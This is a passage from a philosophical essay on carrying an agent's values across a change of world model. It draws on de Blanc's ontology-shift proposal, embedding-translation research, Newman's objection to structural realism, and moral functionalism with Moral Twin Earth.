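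De Blanc imagines a programmer writing the utility function for one ontology that she understands, then having it translated automatically into a family of others before she turns the agent on. This helps only if the family includes the right ontology, and Stanford's history of unconceived alternatives gives reason to doubt that it would. De Blanc also suggests using a single large model from the start, assigning utilities to only some of its states, and letting the agent generalize to the rest. The corridor example shows that the results depend heavily on how the agent generalizes.

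### Translating between text models

Researchers in machine learning have since matched much larger structures, though for other purposes. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers (768 in most of the models described here) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models' lists for the same sentence usually look unrelated. The fifth number in one doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other, much as "carbon atom" has no counterpart among quantum fields. But if both models place texts about cooking near texts about gardening and far from texts about tax, the pattern of distances might be enough to match one model's lists to the other's.

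In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate between such models without showing the translator any text that both models had processed. They gave each model a different million passages from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. Their program, vec2vec, learns to translate in each direction under several conditions. A second network, trained to spot translations, must be unable to tell them from genuine lists, translating there and back must return roughly the original list, and the similarities among a set of texts must stay the same after translation.

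The last two conditions resemble what de Blanc wanted from φ and φ⁻¹, but the scale is very different. To test a translation, Jha and colleagues took 8,192 texts the program had not seen, translated the first model's list for each, and checked whether the nearest of the second model's 8,192 lists belonged to the same text. Guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 tries. For models built on different underlying networks, the translations were right between 82 and 100 per cent of the time. For models built on the same underlying network, they were right at least 99 per cent of the time, but this is less impressive because comparing the lists without translation did just as well.

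On medical records, which are unlike anything in the training passages, the translators' accuracy between models with different underlying networks fell to between 1 and 60 per cent. Translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, were right between 0 and 72 per cent of the time. For one pair of models, removing any single condition from the training reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

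The training was also unreliable. With two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs from different random starting points reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, and for their main results Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. They could measure accuracy because they had the right answers. An agent that has just changed its ontology would not have them, so it would need another way to tell a good translation from a bad one.

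*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) presents a simpler method that works better and makes it clearer where the information comes from. The method groups each model's lists into 20 clusters and measures how similar each cluster's center is to the other centers from the same model. It then looks for the way of pairing one model's clusters with the other's that makes the two tables of similarities agree best.

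Suppose one model has three clusters, whose centers are cooking, gardening and tax. Cooking and gardening have a similarity of 0.6, gardening and tax 0.2, and cooking and tax 0.1. The other model has clusters P, Q and R, and we know only that Q and R have a similarity of 0.6, P and R 0.2, and P and Q 0.1. Then P must be tax, R must be gardening and Q must be cooking. The same reasoning paired Russell's wives with their husbands, but there it used an order instead of degrees of similarity. If cooking and gardening were equally similar to tax, we couldn't tell from the similarities which of Q and R was which.

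The program repeats this step 30 times and combines the results. It then fits a translation and refines it. The fitted translation is close to a pure rotation, which changes the directions of the lists but not the distances between them. In tests on the same five text models, the program was right 96 to 100 per cent of the time. It needed 60,000 sentences and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took days on specialized hardware. Dar reports trouble with only one pair of models, for which the search sometimes settled on a poorer match that was about 90 per cent accurate.

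So for these models, the structure of the distances is enough to identify the counterparts of thousands of texts. Compared with the corridor, this is much better evidence that matching by structure can succeed at all.

### Matching pictures with words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match models of images with models of language, which is closer to an ontology shift than matching two text models. They took ten categories, such as cat, dog and airplane, and averaged an image model's lists over many pictures of each category and a language model's lists over several descriptions of each. Their program then had to match the picture categories to the words using only the distances among the ten image averages and the distances among the ten text averages.

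With ten categories there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all. The best image model, which had learned from pictures alone, matched up to 80 per cent of the categories correctly on one set of pictures and 100 per cent on another, even though no one had ever told either model that a particular picture shows a cat. Guessing would get 10 per cent.

Schnaus and colleagues also tried larger problems, with categories from two sets of 100. Matching was accurate for some groups of up to about 40 categories and became worse as the groups grew. However, they used the correct pairing to choose those groups, picking the categories on which the two models agreed best. The larger results therefore show that well-matched groups exist, but someone who didn't already know the pairing couldn't have found them this way. They also mention concepts such as "freedom of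 speech", which hardly appear in pictures, and most moral concepts are like this.

Their comparison of search methods is a warning for anyone using hill-climbing as de Blanc did. On one of the ten-category problems, random pairings had an average mismatch of 1.81, while the best possible pairing had a mismatch of 0.32 and got every category right. A standard approximate method reduced the mismatch to 0.55, about five-sixths of the way to the best possible, but got only 38 per cent of the categories right. A translation of a value could likewise be nearly optimal by the measure used to find it and still be mostly wrong.

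### Whether learned models converge

These results are what one would expect if the Platonic Representation Hypothesis were true. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, whatever data and methods their makers used. If this were true in general, an agent's old and new world models would probably have enough in common for a method like de Blanc's to match them. But several papers from 2026 have weakened the hypothesis.

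Large models can look alike by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by pairing pictures with the wrong captions and checking how high the similarity scores still are. After the correction, a common measure of overall similarity no longer rose with model size. The models still matched on which items are near neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors are.

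In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison mixed up two choices: how large a region to look at, and whether to compare relations or distances. For large-scale relations, they join all the items into a single network with the shortest total length of links, and count the links that both models share. After the same correction, models agreed about relations at both scales, and larger models generally agreed more. Agreement was much weaker when the distances had to match too.

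A shared link that is 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other counts for 91 per cent of a full match on the most tolerant setting of their test, but for less than a hundredth of 1 per cent on the middle setting. So the weak agreement about distances on the stricter settings shows that the distances are not nearly identical, but they could still be roughly similar.

This is somewhat encouraging for the structural proposal. If ontology shifts resemble the differences between these models, relations such as "more like this than like that" should be easier to carry over than quantities. But a person's values often depend on quantities, as the mother's did when she weighed a chance of heaven against the certainty of limbo.

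In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. The original evidence came from 1,024 pairs of pictures and texts. In a collection that small, a terrier photograph's nearest neighbors may be any pictures of dogs, but in a much larger one they should be other terriers. When they added more data, the agreement collapsed unless they also counted proportionally more items as neighbors. They also found that the newest language models no longer agreed more with image models than slightly weaker ones did.

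Coarse agreement is enough to distinguish dogs from airplanes, but not to settle the cases that trouble people after an ontology shift, like whether a diamond can be made of carbon-14 or whether a chimpanzee is a person. In those cases, people agree roughly on what the concept covers but dispute its exact boundary.

How much two models share also depends on how they were trained and on what we count as sharing. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), each standard of comparison captures a different part of what two models have in common, and the training procedure and objective determine whether separate training runs reliably meet a given standard. For one family of language models, correcting for chance turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. The paper also proves, for a very simple kind of network, that the training procedure determines whether distances agree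 from one run to the next.

Even where models do agree, their human-made training data is a more ordinary explanation than a shared grasp of reality. People wrote about and photographed things of roughly their own size that interested them, and their cameras were built to record the light that human eyes can see. Two models trained on such material learn about dogs and chairs because both had data full of dogs and chairs. A model trained only on simulations of quantum particles might have no cluster that corresponds to either.

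An ontology shift can be a change of this sort, from a theory at one scale to a theory at another. De Blanc's φ then has to group many small-scale states under one large-scale state, and physics doesn't always determine how. To count the particle arrangements compatible with one visible state of a gas, for example, a physicist must first choose how finely to divide up the particles' positions and speeds, and classical mechanics doesn't determine that choice. Some groupings, such as those by temperature, are less arbitrary because they meet the condition in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, but a concept someone values isn't guaranteed to meet it.

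De Blanc expects old and new theories to be similar because they describe the same reality, but this reason is also weaker than it looks. His measure compares predictions, so Newton's and Einstein's theories would be nearly isomorphic for everyday objects. The theories still differ on what the sisters wanted, which was to light their candles at the same moment. Once the sisters live light years apart, "the same moment" depends on the reference frame in Einstein's theory but not in Newton's.

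A more direct test would use two models that differ the way an old theory differs from a new one. Researchers could train one text model only on writing from before 1900 and another on modern writing, then match their words using only the distances between words within each model. They could then see what the method pairs with "ether", "phlogiston" and "soul". If it paired "ether" with "electromagnetic field", that would support the idea that structure can identify successors as well as synonyms.

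## Whether relations alone can pick out what was valued

The programs that matched one text model with another had no information about what any list of numbers stood for, but the researchers did tell them to compare the same relation in both models, the similarity between lists. A person whose theory has changed may not know which relation in the new theory corresponds to the one she cared about. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed how little a person in that situation can learn from a bare pattern of relations.

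### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we know both the qualities and the structure of what we perceive, but only the structure of the rest of the physical world. Newman replied in "Mr. Russell's 'Causal Theory of Perception'" (1928) that we would then know almost nothing about the rest, because any collection with enough members can have any structure.

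A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose Ada is the mother of Beth, Beth is the mother of Cora, and a drawer contains a fork, a spoon and a knife.

1. Pair each woman with a different item, say Ada with the fork, Beth with the spoon and Cora with the knife. This is possible because there are at least as many items as women.
2. Define a relation S among the items. One item has S to another if and only if the first item's woman is the mother of the second item's woman. So the fork has S to the spoon, the spoon has S to the knife, and S holds nowhere else.
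3. The family under motherhood and the cutlery under S now have the same structure, because we defined S to make this true.

The same steps work for any structure, however complicated, with one new relation for each relation in the original. So if someone tells us that some relation gives the things in the drawer the structure of Ada's family, we learn only that the drawer contains at least three things. If Russell was right about the limits of our knowledge, physicists could discover nothing about the unperceived world except how many things are in it. Russell accepted the point in a letter to Newman, which Demopoulos and Friedman quote at length in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. He wrote that his claim was "either false or trivial" and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed.

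Newman considered the objection that S isn't a real relation because we made it up by listing pairs. He calls a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. But once things have names, it is easy to find real relations that join the same pairs. His example has four events named *a*, α, β and γ, with the first joined to each of the other three. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" joins exactly those pairs, and it isn't fictitious. It is trivial, but excluding it for that reason requires telling important relations from trivial ones. We can't do that if all we know about a relation is which things it joins.

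For values, the relation is often "better than". Suppose a farmer believes the spirit of his valley is always happy, calm, restless or angry, and prefers these in that order. Then he stops believing in the spirit, and his new theory describes four states of the valley: steady rain, frost, drought and flood. If he has kept only the fact that there were four outcomes in a strict order, he can rank the new states in 24 ways, six of which put drought first. The grieving mother had the same trouble with three outcomes, and Newman's proof shows that more outcomes or more complicated relations wouldn't have helped her.

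### The version for Ramsey sentences

The farmer probably also had beliefs connecting the spirit with ordinary things, for example that the river runs clear whenever the spirit is happy. A Ramsey sentence would keep the words "river" and "clear" and replace only the terms for the spirit's moods with variables, so it seems to escape Newman's objection.

Demopoulos and Friedman argued in 1985 that it mostly doesn't. If a theory is consistent, and everything it implies about what we can observe is true, then its Ramsey sentence is true as well, provided the world contains the right number of unobserved things. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, made this exact in 2004. Call a collection of things and relations a model of a theory if the theory is true of it. Ketland proved that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that meets two conditions:

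- its observable part has the same structure as the observable part of the world, under the relations we observe
- it contains as many unobservable things as the world does.

The less obvious half of the proof uses the cutlery argument. Given such a model, we pair its unobservable things with the world's and carry the model's relations across. The resulting relations in the actual world make the Ramsey sentence true.

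Ketland also found a small mistake in the earlier version. A theory can have only true consequences about what we can observe and still have no model that matches the observable world. In his example from arithmetic, a theory implies that each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on lacks a certain property, but also implies that something has it. Everything the theory implies in pure arithmetic is true, but the theory isn't true of any collection that contains only the ordinary numbers.

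A theory's Ramsey sentence contains everything the theory implies about the observable world, along with a claim about how many unobservable things there are. Van Fraassen's constructive empiricists, who believe only that a theory is correct about what we can observe, already accept the first part. Newman's objection is therefore that structural realists who rely on Ramsey sentences add to constructive empiricism only the claim about number. People often overstate the objection by claiming that a Ramsey sentence is only a claim about number. Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, finds this mistake in a 2007 paper by Worrall.

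This matters to anyone who values something they cannot observe directly. For example, a surgeon might want her patient not to be in pain, and might explain pain in two clauses that use "X" in place of the word "pain".

1. Anyone who winces involuntarily has X.
2. Anyone who has X and is able to move winces.

Being in pain fits both clauses, at least roughly, but so does wincing involuntarily. Suppose a drug has paralyzed the patient without dulling his pain. He isn't wincing, so he lacks a property that fits both clauses. If the surgeon's goal is only that he lack some such property, she has achieved it, although he can feel the knife.

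She can rule out this result by adding that anyone whose nerves are carrying signals from a cut to the brain has X. Wincing doesn't fit this addition, because the paralyzed patient has the signals but doesn't wince. It helps because instruments can detect nerve signals. If she had connected X only with further hidden properties, Y and Z, in ways that made no observable difference, we could have chosen Y and Z so that wincing still fit.

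### When the relation is already known

Newman didn't think all claims about structure are empty. He wrote that the important ones concern the structure that "a given, definite, relation" sets up among some things. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) separates two readings of the dispute along these lines. If we leave all the relations unspecified, we know only how many objects there are. If our knowledge singles out a particular structure, we know something far from trivial, which is how the relations hold among the objects, though not which objects they are.

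So the farmer would avoid Newman's problem if he knew which ordering of the valley's states to compare with his old ranking. He could still face another problem that is easily confused with it, which I will call the symmetry problem. If a structure matches itself in more than one way, it also matches any other structure of the same form in more than one way.

Newman's paper contains a good example. Four people, A, B, C and D, form a ring in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs are strangers. Suppose we have a complete and accurate map of the ring, with a dot for each person and a line for each acquaintance, but no names. Even though we know what the lines mean, A could be any of the four dots and B could be the next dot in either direction, so there are eight ways to match the people with the dots. Someone who cares about A in particular can't tell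 from the map which dot she is.

The two problems pull in opposite directions, as counting shows for three structures on four things.

| Structure | Different relations with this structure that we could define on four new things | Matches once we know the relation on the new things |
|---|---|---|
| A strict ranking | 24 | 1 |
| One thing joined to each of the other three | 4 | 6 |
| A ring, with each thing joined to its two neighbors | 3 | 8 |

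In each row the two numbers multiply to 24, the number of ways to pair four things with four others. A ranking gives every member a different position, so if the farmer knows the new ranking, only one match is possible. But if the relation is left open, he can define all 24 rankings. A ring barely distinguishes its members, so he can define only a few rings but can match each one in many ways. Adding detail to a structure can therefore solve the symmetry problem, but it doesn't help with Newman's problem.

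### The corridor without names

De Blanc's agent avoided both problems because its actions and sensations were anchors. Suppose somebody moves the agent's program into a new body without recording which motor commands mean "left" and "right" or which sensor reading goes with which end of the corridor. His paper doesn't cover this case, but the result follows from his tables.

In the old corridor, moving left takes the agent from square 4 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1, and leaves it on 1 if it is already there. Swapping square 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 mirrors the corridor. The table for moving left then takes the agent from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, and leaves it on 4, which is the original table for moving right. The reading "left end" moves from square 1 to square 4, where the agent used to get "right end". So if the two actions swap names, and the two end readings do too, the mirrored corridor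 is the same as the original. The five-square corridor has the same symmetry.

We can reverse de Blanc's map φ by matching new square 1 to the old squares previously matched to new square 5, new square 2 to those matched to 4, and so on. The sum that he minimizes doesn't change. The term that compared moving right in both models now compares moving right in the new model with moving left in the old one, and it equals the former term for moving left. The other terms change places in the same way. Since the two maps score equally, further searching cannot favor one over the other. But the old utilities, (0, 0, 0, 1), which favored standing at the right end, now become (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which favor standing at the left end.

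Averaging the two maps would give each end a utility of 0.5, so the agent would be indifferent between the place its builder wanted and the place furthest from it.

One fixed meaning is enough to prevent this. If the reading "right end" keeps its meaning, then new square 5 must match old square 4, because no other squares produce that reading. The command that leaves the agent in place on that square must then be "move right". Fixing the meaning of one command also works, because the right end is the square where moving right leaves the agent in place. A person in a comparable position may need only one old word that she is sure she still understands.

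### Replies and their costs

Philosophers have mostly answered Newman by allowing some knowledge that isn't purely structural. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, mentions a common complaint that such answers "give up the spirit" of structural realism. Someone who only wants to carry a value across an ontology shift isn't defending that doctrine, so she can ignore the complaint, but she still needs to know what she would have to accept to use each answer.

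The simplest approach is to keep observational terms fixed, as Ramsey sentences do. Worrall and Elie Zahar think this leaves a theory with enough content for a form of realism, because its Ramsey sentence compactly captures what the theory implies about all past, present and future phenomena. Ruyant (2018), in *Structural Realism or Modal Empiricism?*, answers that constructive empiricists believe the same things about the phenomena. For the farmer, keeping observational terms fixed would mean valuing whatever state of the valley goes with a clear river. If a clear river was only ever a sign of what he cared about, he would now value the sign instead, which is what de Blanc feared would happen to an agent with a goal about its own sensations.

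A more generous version of the Ramsey sentence also keeps words that apply to both observable and unobservable things, such as "smaller than", which means the same thing for atoms and molecules as for cats and dogs. Pierre Cruse, and later Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, proposed keeping these words so that they restrict what the unobservable things can be like. Ruyant thinks this is a limited improvement, since the objection still applies to the part of a theory that concerns only unobservable things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Demopoulos denies that it helps at all. In his view, the Ramsey sentence still adds only a claim about how many things there are to what the theory implies about observation.

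I think words like "before", "inside", "part of" and "near" are more useful for values than for defending realism. They apply to nearly everything, and people use them constantly to describe what they care about. Newman suggested that Russell could rescue his theory by admitting direct knowledge of one relation, which holds between events that overlap or happen close together in space and time. Russell wrote back that he had always assumed something like it. Newman warned that if we know one thing about the unperceived world beyond its structure, it is hard to say why we couldn't know others, which would help the farmer.

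Another reply is to count only natural relations, the kind that a complete science would mention, and exclude made-up ones like S. Rudolf Carnap tried this in 1928, in a book that aimed to define every scientific concept by structure alone. He noticed that shuffling the basic elements produces new relations with exactly the same structure as the old ones. To exclude these, he required relations to be "founded", which meant roughly that they are natural and that people can experience them, and he proposed to treat this as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman find it absurd that logic could supply such a concept. Knowing that a relation is natural is knowing more than its structure. Melia and Saatsi add that scientists change their minds about which properties are natural, and that being phlogiston was once thought to be one.

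Requiring relations to be natural would leave the farmer with too many answers. He could order the four states of his valley by rainfall or by temperature. Both orderings are natural, but they differ. The requirement might also exclude the right answer, because many relations that matter to people, such as being someone's godmother or sharing a birthday, would never appear in a complete physics.

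The last reply, which Melia and Saatsi prefer, uses causal relations or modal ones, which concern what must or could happen. They would add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the theory's language. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this works only with the kind of restriction on relations that Melia and Saatsi had rejected. Ruyant objects that we can rewrite "necessarily" as "in every possible world", and that the theorem about Ramsey sentences then applies as before. The new Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory is right about what people would observe in every physically possible world, and those worlds contain enough things. Ruyant's name for believing this much is "modal empiricism", which he considers reasonable and possibly the best view available, but not realism.

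He also argues that necessary relations don't survive theory change as well as they seem to. According to Galileo's law, falling objects accelerate at 9.8 meters per second per second. Physicists kept the law, but in their present theories it holds only because the Earth happens to have the mass and size it does. Objects necessarily fall at that rate on a planet with that mass and size, but it isn't necessary that objects on Earth do, because the Earth could have been lighter.

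If Ruyant is right, the modal reply fails as a defense of structural realism, but it still helps the surgeon. Her paralyzed patient isn't wincing, but he would wince if the drug wore off. If she requires X to explain what patients would do as well as what they actually do, then wincing no longer fits her description, and the patient has X after all. She doesn't need to settle whether her description reaches beyond possible observations, but some people do. Catholics believe that the bread at Mass becomes the body of Christ while keeping every appearance of bread, so no possible test could reveal the difference. If someone values that difference, a description in terms of possible observations leaves out all of what they value.

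### Why a rich structure can have a single match

A small change can break the symmetry. Suppose the leftmost square in de Blanc's corridor has a sticky floor, so half of the agent's attempts to leave it fail, and both models include this. The mirrored map would then pair a sticky square with an ordinary one and make false predictions, so the agent could find the right end without knowing the name of any action or sensation.

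In larger structures, accidents of this sort almost certainly remove every symmetry. If a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a group know each other, two people are interchangeable only if everyone else knows both of them or neither. In a group of ten, each of the eight others meets this condition with probability one half, so a given pair is interchangeable with probability 1/256. There are 45 pairs, so the chance that any pair is interchangeable is at most 45/256, or about 18 per cent. In a group of twenty, there are 190 pairs, each interchangeable with probability 1/262,144, so the chance is less than one in a thousand. Symmetries in which more than two people change places at once are rarer still.

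This explains how the matching programs could identify thousands of texts without labels. The similarities among thousands of lists of numbers are so varied that an exact symmetry is hardly possible. Newman's theorem still holds for these lists, because anyone free to choose the relation could arrange them, or the same number of pebbles, in any pattern, but the programs were not free to choose it.

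In practice the two structures agree only roughly, so a near symmetry can cause as much error as an exact one. For example, identical twins at the same school may know almost the same people. If two maps of the school's friendships differ by a few lines, the best match between them may swap the twins and get everyone else right. This match would score well on any overall measure, but it would be unacceptable to their mother, who cares which twin is which.

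## Whether moral terms are fixed by their place in moral theory

Moral functionalists hold that a moral word gets its meaning from its place in ordinary moral belief. If two properties could fill that place, the word's meaning wouldn't settle which one it refers to. Someone who used a value's moral role to carry it into a new ontology could then pick the wrong property and have no way of noticing.

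### Words that can change places

Michael Smith accepted much of the functionalist approach in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, but he thought it had a permutation problem, because its definitions could stay true if we rearranged which word goes with which thing. He illustrated this with color. Much of what everybody knows about colors relates them to one another or to the way they look. For example, orange is more like red than like blue, and red things look red to normal people in daylight. If we replace every color word with a variable, including the one in "look red", we learn only that things with X look X, and that X is more like Y than like Z. This is as true of green as of red, so it can't define "red".

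Suppose six colors are arranged in a circle, in the order red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple, and a simplified theory specifies only which colors are neighbors. If each name moves one place around the circle, so that "red" applies to orange things and "purple" to red ones, every statement in the theory is still true. There are six such rotations, including the one that leaves every name in place, and six more that also reverse the order, so the names fit the colors in twelve ways.

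Moral words would have the same trouble if we knew only their links to one another. Suppose a moral theory had just two clauses.

1. Virtuous people tend to do what is right, and vicious people tend to do what is wrong.
2. It is right to bring about what is good, and wrong to bring about what is bad.

If we swap "virtuous" with "vicious", "right" with "wrong" and "good" with "bad", each clause contains the same two statements as before, in the opposite order. The theory therefore fits a morality and its exact reverse equally well.

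Some links among moral words do break this symmetry. Many people believe that in any situation at least one of a person's options is right, in the sense of permissible. The swapped version, that at least one option is always wrong, is false, because when a diner chooses between two soups, neither choice is wrong. But philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, would reject the original claim too.

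Jackson and Pettit don't need such clauses, because the input and output clauses of folk morality tie moral words to descriptive facts and to motivation. For example, killing is typically wrong, but after the swap it would typically be right, which hardly anyone believes. One clause like this is enough to rule out the swap, just as one sensor reading with a fixed meaning was enough to prevent a reversed match in de Blanc's corridor. The color circle needs two clauses. If ripe tomatoes are red, the names can't rotate around the circle, but they can still flip, so that orange trades places with purple and yellow with blue. If clear skies are also blue, the names can't flip either.

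A person who has never seen a tomato can know what "red" means, so one might doubt that facts about tomatoes belong in its definition. The way children learn moral words partly answers this doubt. Jackson and Pettit say that parents point to examples of good and bad behavior, teach their children to reason with moral words, and show them what behavior to expect from people who call an act wrong. A child who learned only the links among the words would be like someone trying to learn Croatian from a Croatian dictionary. Most English speakers have never heard of "moralno dobro", the Croatian for "morally good", so they can't intend their own words to mean the same thing. Yet an English speaker and a Croatian speaker can disagree about mercy killing, and Jackson and Pettit think this is because they have mastered the same clauses.

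The links to motivation are looser than the links to examples. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, mentions especially perverse people, who may be moved to act by considerations they know count against the act. If a whole village were like this, a translator who relied on motivation alone would translate the villagers' word for "wrong" as "right".

The functionalist answer also needs examples that outlast the old theory. A man whose clearest examples of wrongdoing were insults to forest spirits loses those examples when he stops believing in the spirits, and his remaining moral terms may be linked mainly to one another.

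### More than one fit

Links to descriptive facts can remove every symmetry from a moral theory and still leave several sets of properties that fit it. So Williamson's objection to Jackson applies even where the permutation problem doesn't. The objection is that if folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that at least one set of properties fits it, several sets may fit.

A town's folk morality might have only a few clauses, about promises, theft and the way people act on their moral beliefs, and two sets of properties might fit them all. In one set, right acts benefit the town in the long run and wrong acts harm it. In the other, right acts follow the town's customs and wrong acts break them. Keeping a promise both benefits the town and follows its customs. Opening a shop on the day of rest benefits the town but breaks a custom. What definitions based on those clauses imply about the shop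 depends on how we handle the tie between the two sets.

| An act is right, or wrong, if it has the matching property in... | Keeping a promise | Opening a shop on the day of rest |
|---|---|---|
| at least one set that fits | Right | Both right and wrong |
| the only set that fits | Neither | Neither |
| every set that fits | Right | Neither |

Jackson and Pettit's printed formula has the form of the top row, which gives sensible results only if a single set fits. Robinson describes the method in the form of the middle row, under which a tie would leave the town with no right or wrong acts. The bottom row is the most useful for a translator. It keeps the judgements on which the candidates agree, but it leaves the question of the shop open and gives no help in answering it.

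Jackson can reply that mature folk morality, the result of enough debate and reflection, will have more clauses than present folk morality and so fewer ties. Robinson points out that fundamental moral debate may last as long as the human race. In that case mature folk morality is only what people would believe if they kept debating and reflecting, and someone who has to translate a value this year can't consult it.

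Jackson had a separate reason to expect each moral word to match some descriptive property. Nearly everyone grants that if one act deserves punishment and another doesn't, the acts must also differ in some way that we can describe without moral words. In other words, the moral supervenes on the nonmoral. Jackson concluded that each moral property belongs to exactly the same things as some descriptive property. Williamson answers that this follows only from stronger, more doubtful claims about supervenience than the one Jackson cites. Even if Jackson were right, the argument would show that a matching property exists, but not that the commonplaces of folk morality are enough to identify it.

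### Moral Twin Earth

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and seas, which its people call "water", is not H₂O. Putnam argued that their word refers to their liquid and ours refers to H₂O, even though both peoples would describe what they call "water" in the same way. Some moral realists, including Richard Boyd, have adopted a similar account of moral words. On their view "good" refers, roughly, to whatever natural property causally regulates our use of the word, as H₂O regulates our use of "water".

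Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in 1991 by imagining Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" as we do, to recommend acts and to settle whom to praise and blame. Suppose our use of the word responds to whether an act increases overall pleasure, and theirs to whether it follows certain accepted rules. On Boyd's account, the two words refer to different properties. If we say that breaking a rule is right and they say it isn't, we could both be correct, as two people talking about "banks" could be if one meant riverbanks and the other meant financial institutions. Horgan and Timmons think we would plainly be disagreeing. They conclude that a moral word's meaning lies in the way it guides action, and use this to defend non-cognitivism.

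In 2009 Horgan and Timmons applied the same argument to moral functionalism. If two communities have somewhat different folk moralities, the functionalist's definitions may give "obligatory" a different reference in each. A speaker from one community can then say that giving to charity is obligatory, a speaker from the other can deny it, and both speak truly. Horgan and Timmons add that functionalism is unacceptably centered on humans, because it implies that a species with a different folk morality has no moral concepts.

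A person before and after an ontology shift is in a similar position to the two communities. While she was religious, her use of "right" may have responded to what scripture commands, and now it responds to human welfare. On Boyd's account, the word now refers to something else. If Horgan and Timmons are correct, she has only changed her mind about what is right, because the word still guides her actions as it did before. But survival in this sense requires very little, since the word would have the same role even if she came to use it to recommend cruelty and praised and blamed people accordingly.

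Not everyone shares the intuition that the two communities disagree. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, finds it unclear whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed about whether it is "permissible" to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice. He recommends first asking what determines the content of people's beliefs. One theory he examines is that, within certain limits, people's beliefs have whichever contents make the most of them true. If so, each community may be applying its moral words correctly in most cases, and the two may not contradict each other. Dogramaci leaves open how to choose, on this theory, between permuted assignments of concepts that make equally many beliefs true, so Smith's problem isn't unique to functionalism.

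### Moral kinds

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, accepts that a natural property's influence on a word doesn't settle what the word refers to, but he thinks we can keep most of Boyd's account. We defer to science about which samples belong to the same kind as the water around us, and he says that with "good" we defer to the best moral theory. So if pleasure regulates our use of "good" and preference satisfaction regulates its use on Twin Earth, the two words can still mean the same, provided that the pleasures and the satisfied preferences are all instances of goodness.

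He finds some support in how people respond to the example. Someone convinced that goodness is pleasure should be willing to say that a Twin Earth word regulated by something else doesn't mean "good". Those who refuse to say this also tend to reject the theory that goodness is pleasure.

This account is little help to someone who doesn't yet have the best moral theory, which she would need to find out what her old word referred to. However, Sayre-McCord also describes a test that doesn't require that theory. Someone who calls everything that glitters "gold" may still be talking about gold, if she would change her criterion after learning more about what her samples are. If she wouldn't, she probably just means "what glitters". The same test distinguishes a community with mistaken views about justice from one that uses "justice" for whatever conforms to its existing rules, however unfair they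 are.

### Disagreeing with different meanings

Another reply to Horgan and Timmons is that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words. Elliott and Isserow give an example in *Moral Kombat*. Kano seems to say that it is permissible to torture conscious beings for fun, and Sonya is horrified. In Kano's dialect, however, "conscious" means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because his belief implies that it is permissible to torture for fun a conscious being that can speak, and hers implies that it isn't.

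Elliott and Isserow apply this to the dispute about charity. Even if "obligatory" refers to different properties in the two communities, people in both think that what they call obligations give them especially weighty reasons unrelated to self-interest. So Sonya believes there are usually weighty reasons of this kind to give to charity, and Kano believes there aren't. They can state this disagreement without using the word "obligatory". Elliott and Isserow add that there may not be two moralities of the kind Horgan and Timmons need, similar enough for their followers to seem to disagree, yet different enough for their words to refer to different properties.

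The reply works only if the two communities share the concept of a reason. Elliott and Isserow argue that people can have this concept without any particular moral concepts. That makes it plausible that the communities share it, but an opponent could describe another planet where "reason" also differs.

Robinson is more willing to leave some disputes unresolved. If two guests argue about whether a room with a divan has a sofa, each may be right by his own definition, and there is nothing more to discuss. But if one person thinks assisted dying is always wrong because human life is sacred, and another thinks it is often right because it spares suffering, they seem to disagree even if they have different concepts of rightness. Robinson believes that in some such disputes there is no neutral standpoint from which either side is correct. The same could happen to a person translating her own value,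 if two possible successors to it both fit the facts and the way she used her words.

### Properties that attract reference

David Lewis suggested that words tend to refer to natural properties, the ones that mark real divisions in the world. Philosophers call these properties reference magnets. Our past use of "water" fits H₂O, but it also fits "H₂O until 2100 and alcohol afterwards". On this view, "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O is much more natural.

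Mark van Roojen, among others, has used reference magnetism to answer Moral Twin Earth. If one candidate for rightness is much more natural than its rivals, both communities' words could refer to it despite the differences in how they use them. At least one community would then often be mistaken about rightness. Such a candidate could also break ties of the kind Williamson describes.

Smith finds this tempting but doesn't commit to it. He now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he assumed in 1994, and he no longer thinks his argument depends on what everyone means by moral words. He claims instead that some moral concepts are available to anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world, which includes agents who have knowledge and act on their desires. If he is right, these concepts should survive any ontology shift that leaves agents in place. But he thinks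 they lead to a particular moral theory, in which people have duties besides promoting good outcomes. A person's old values may not fit that theory.

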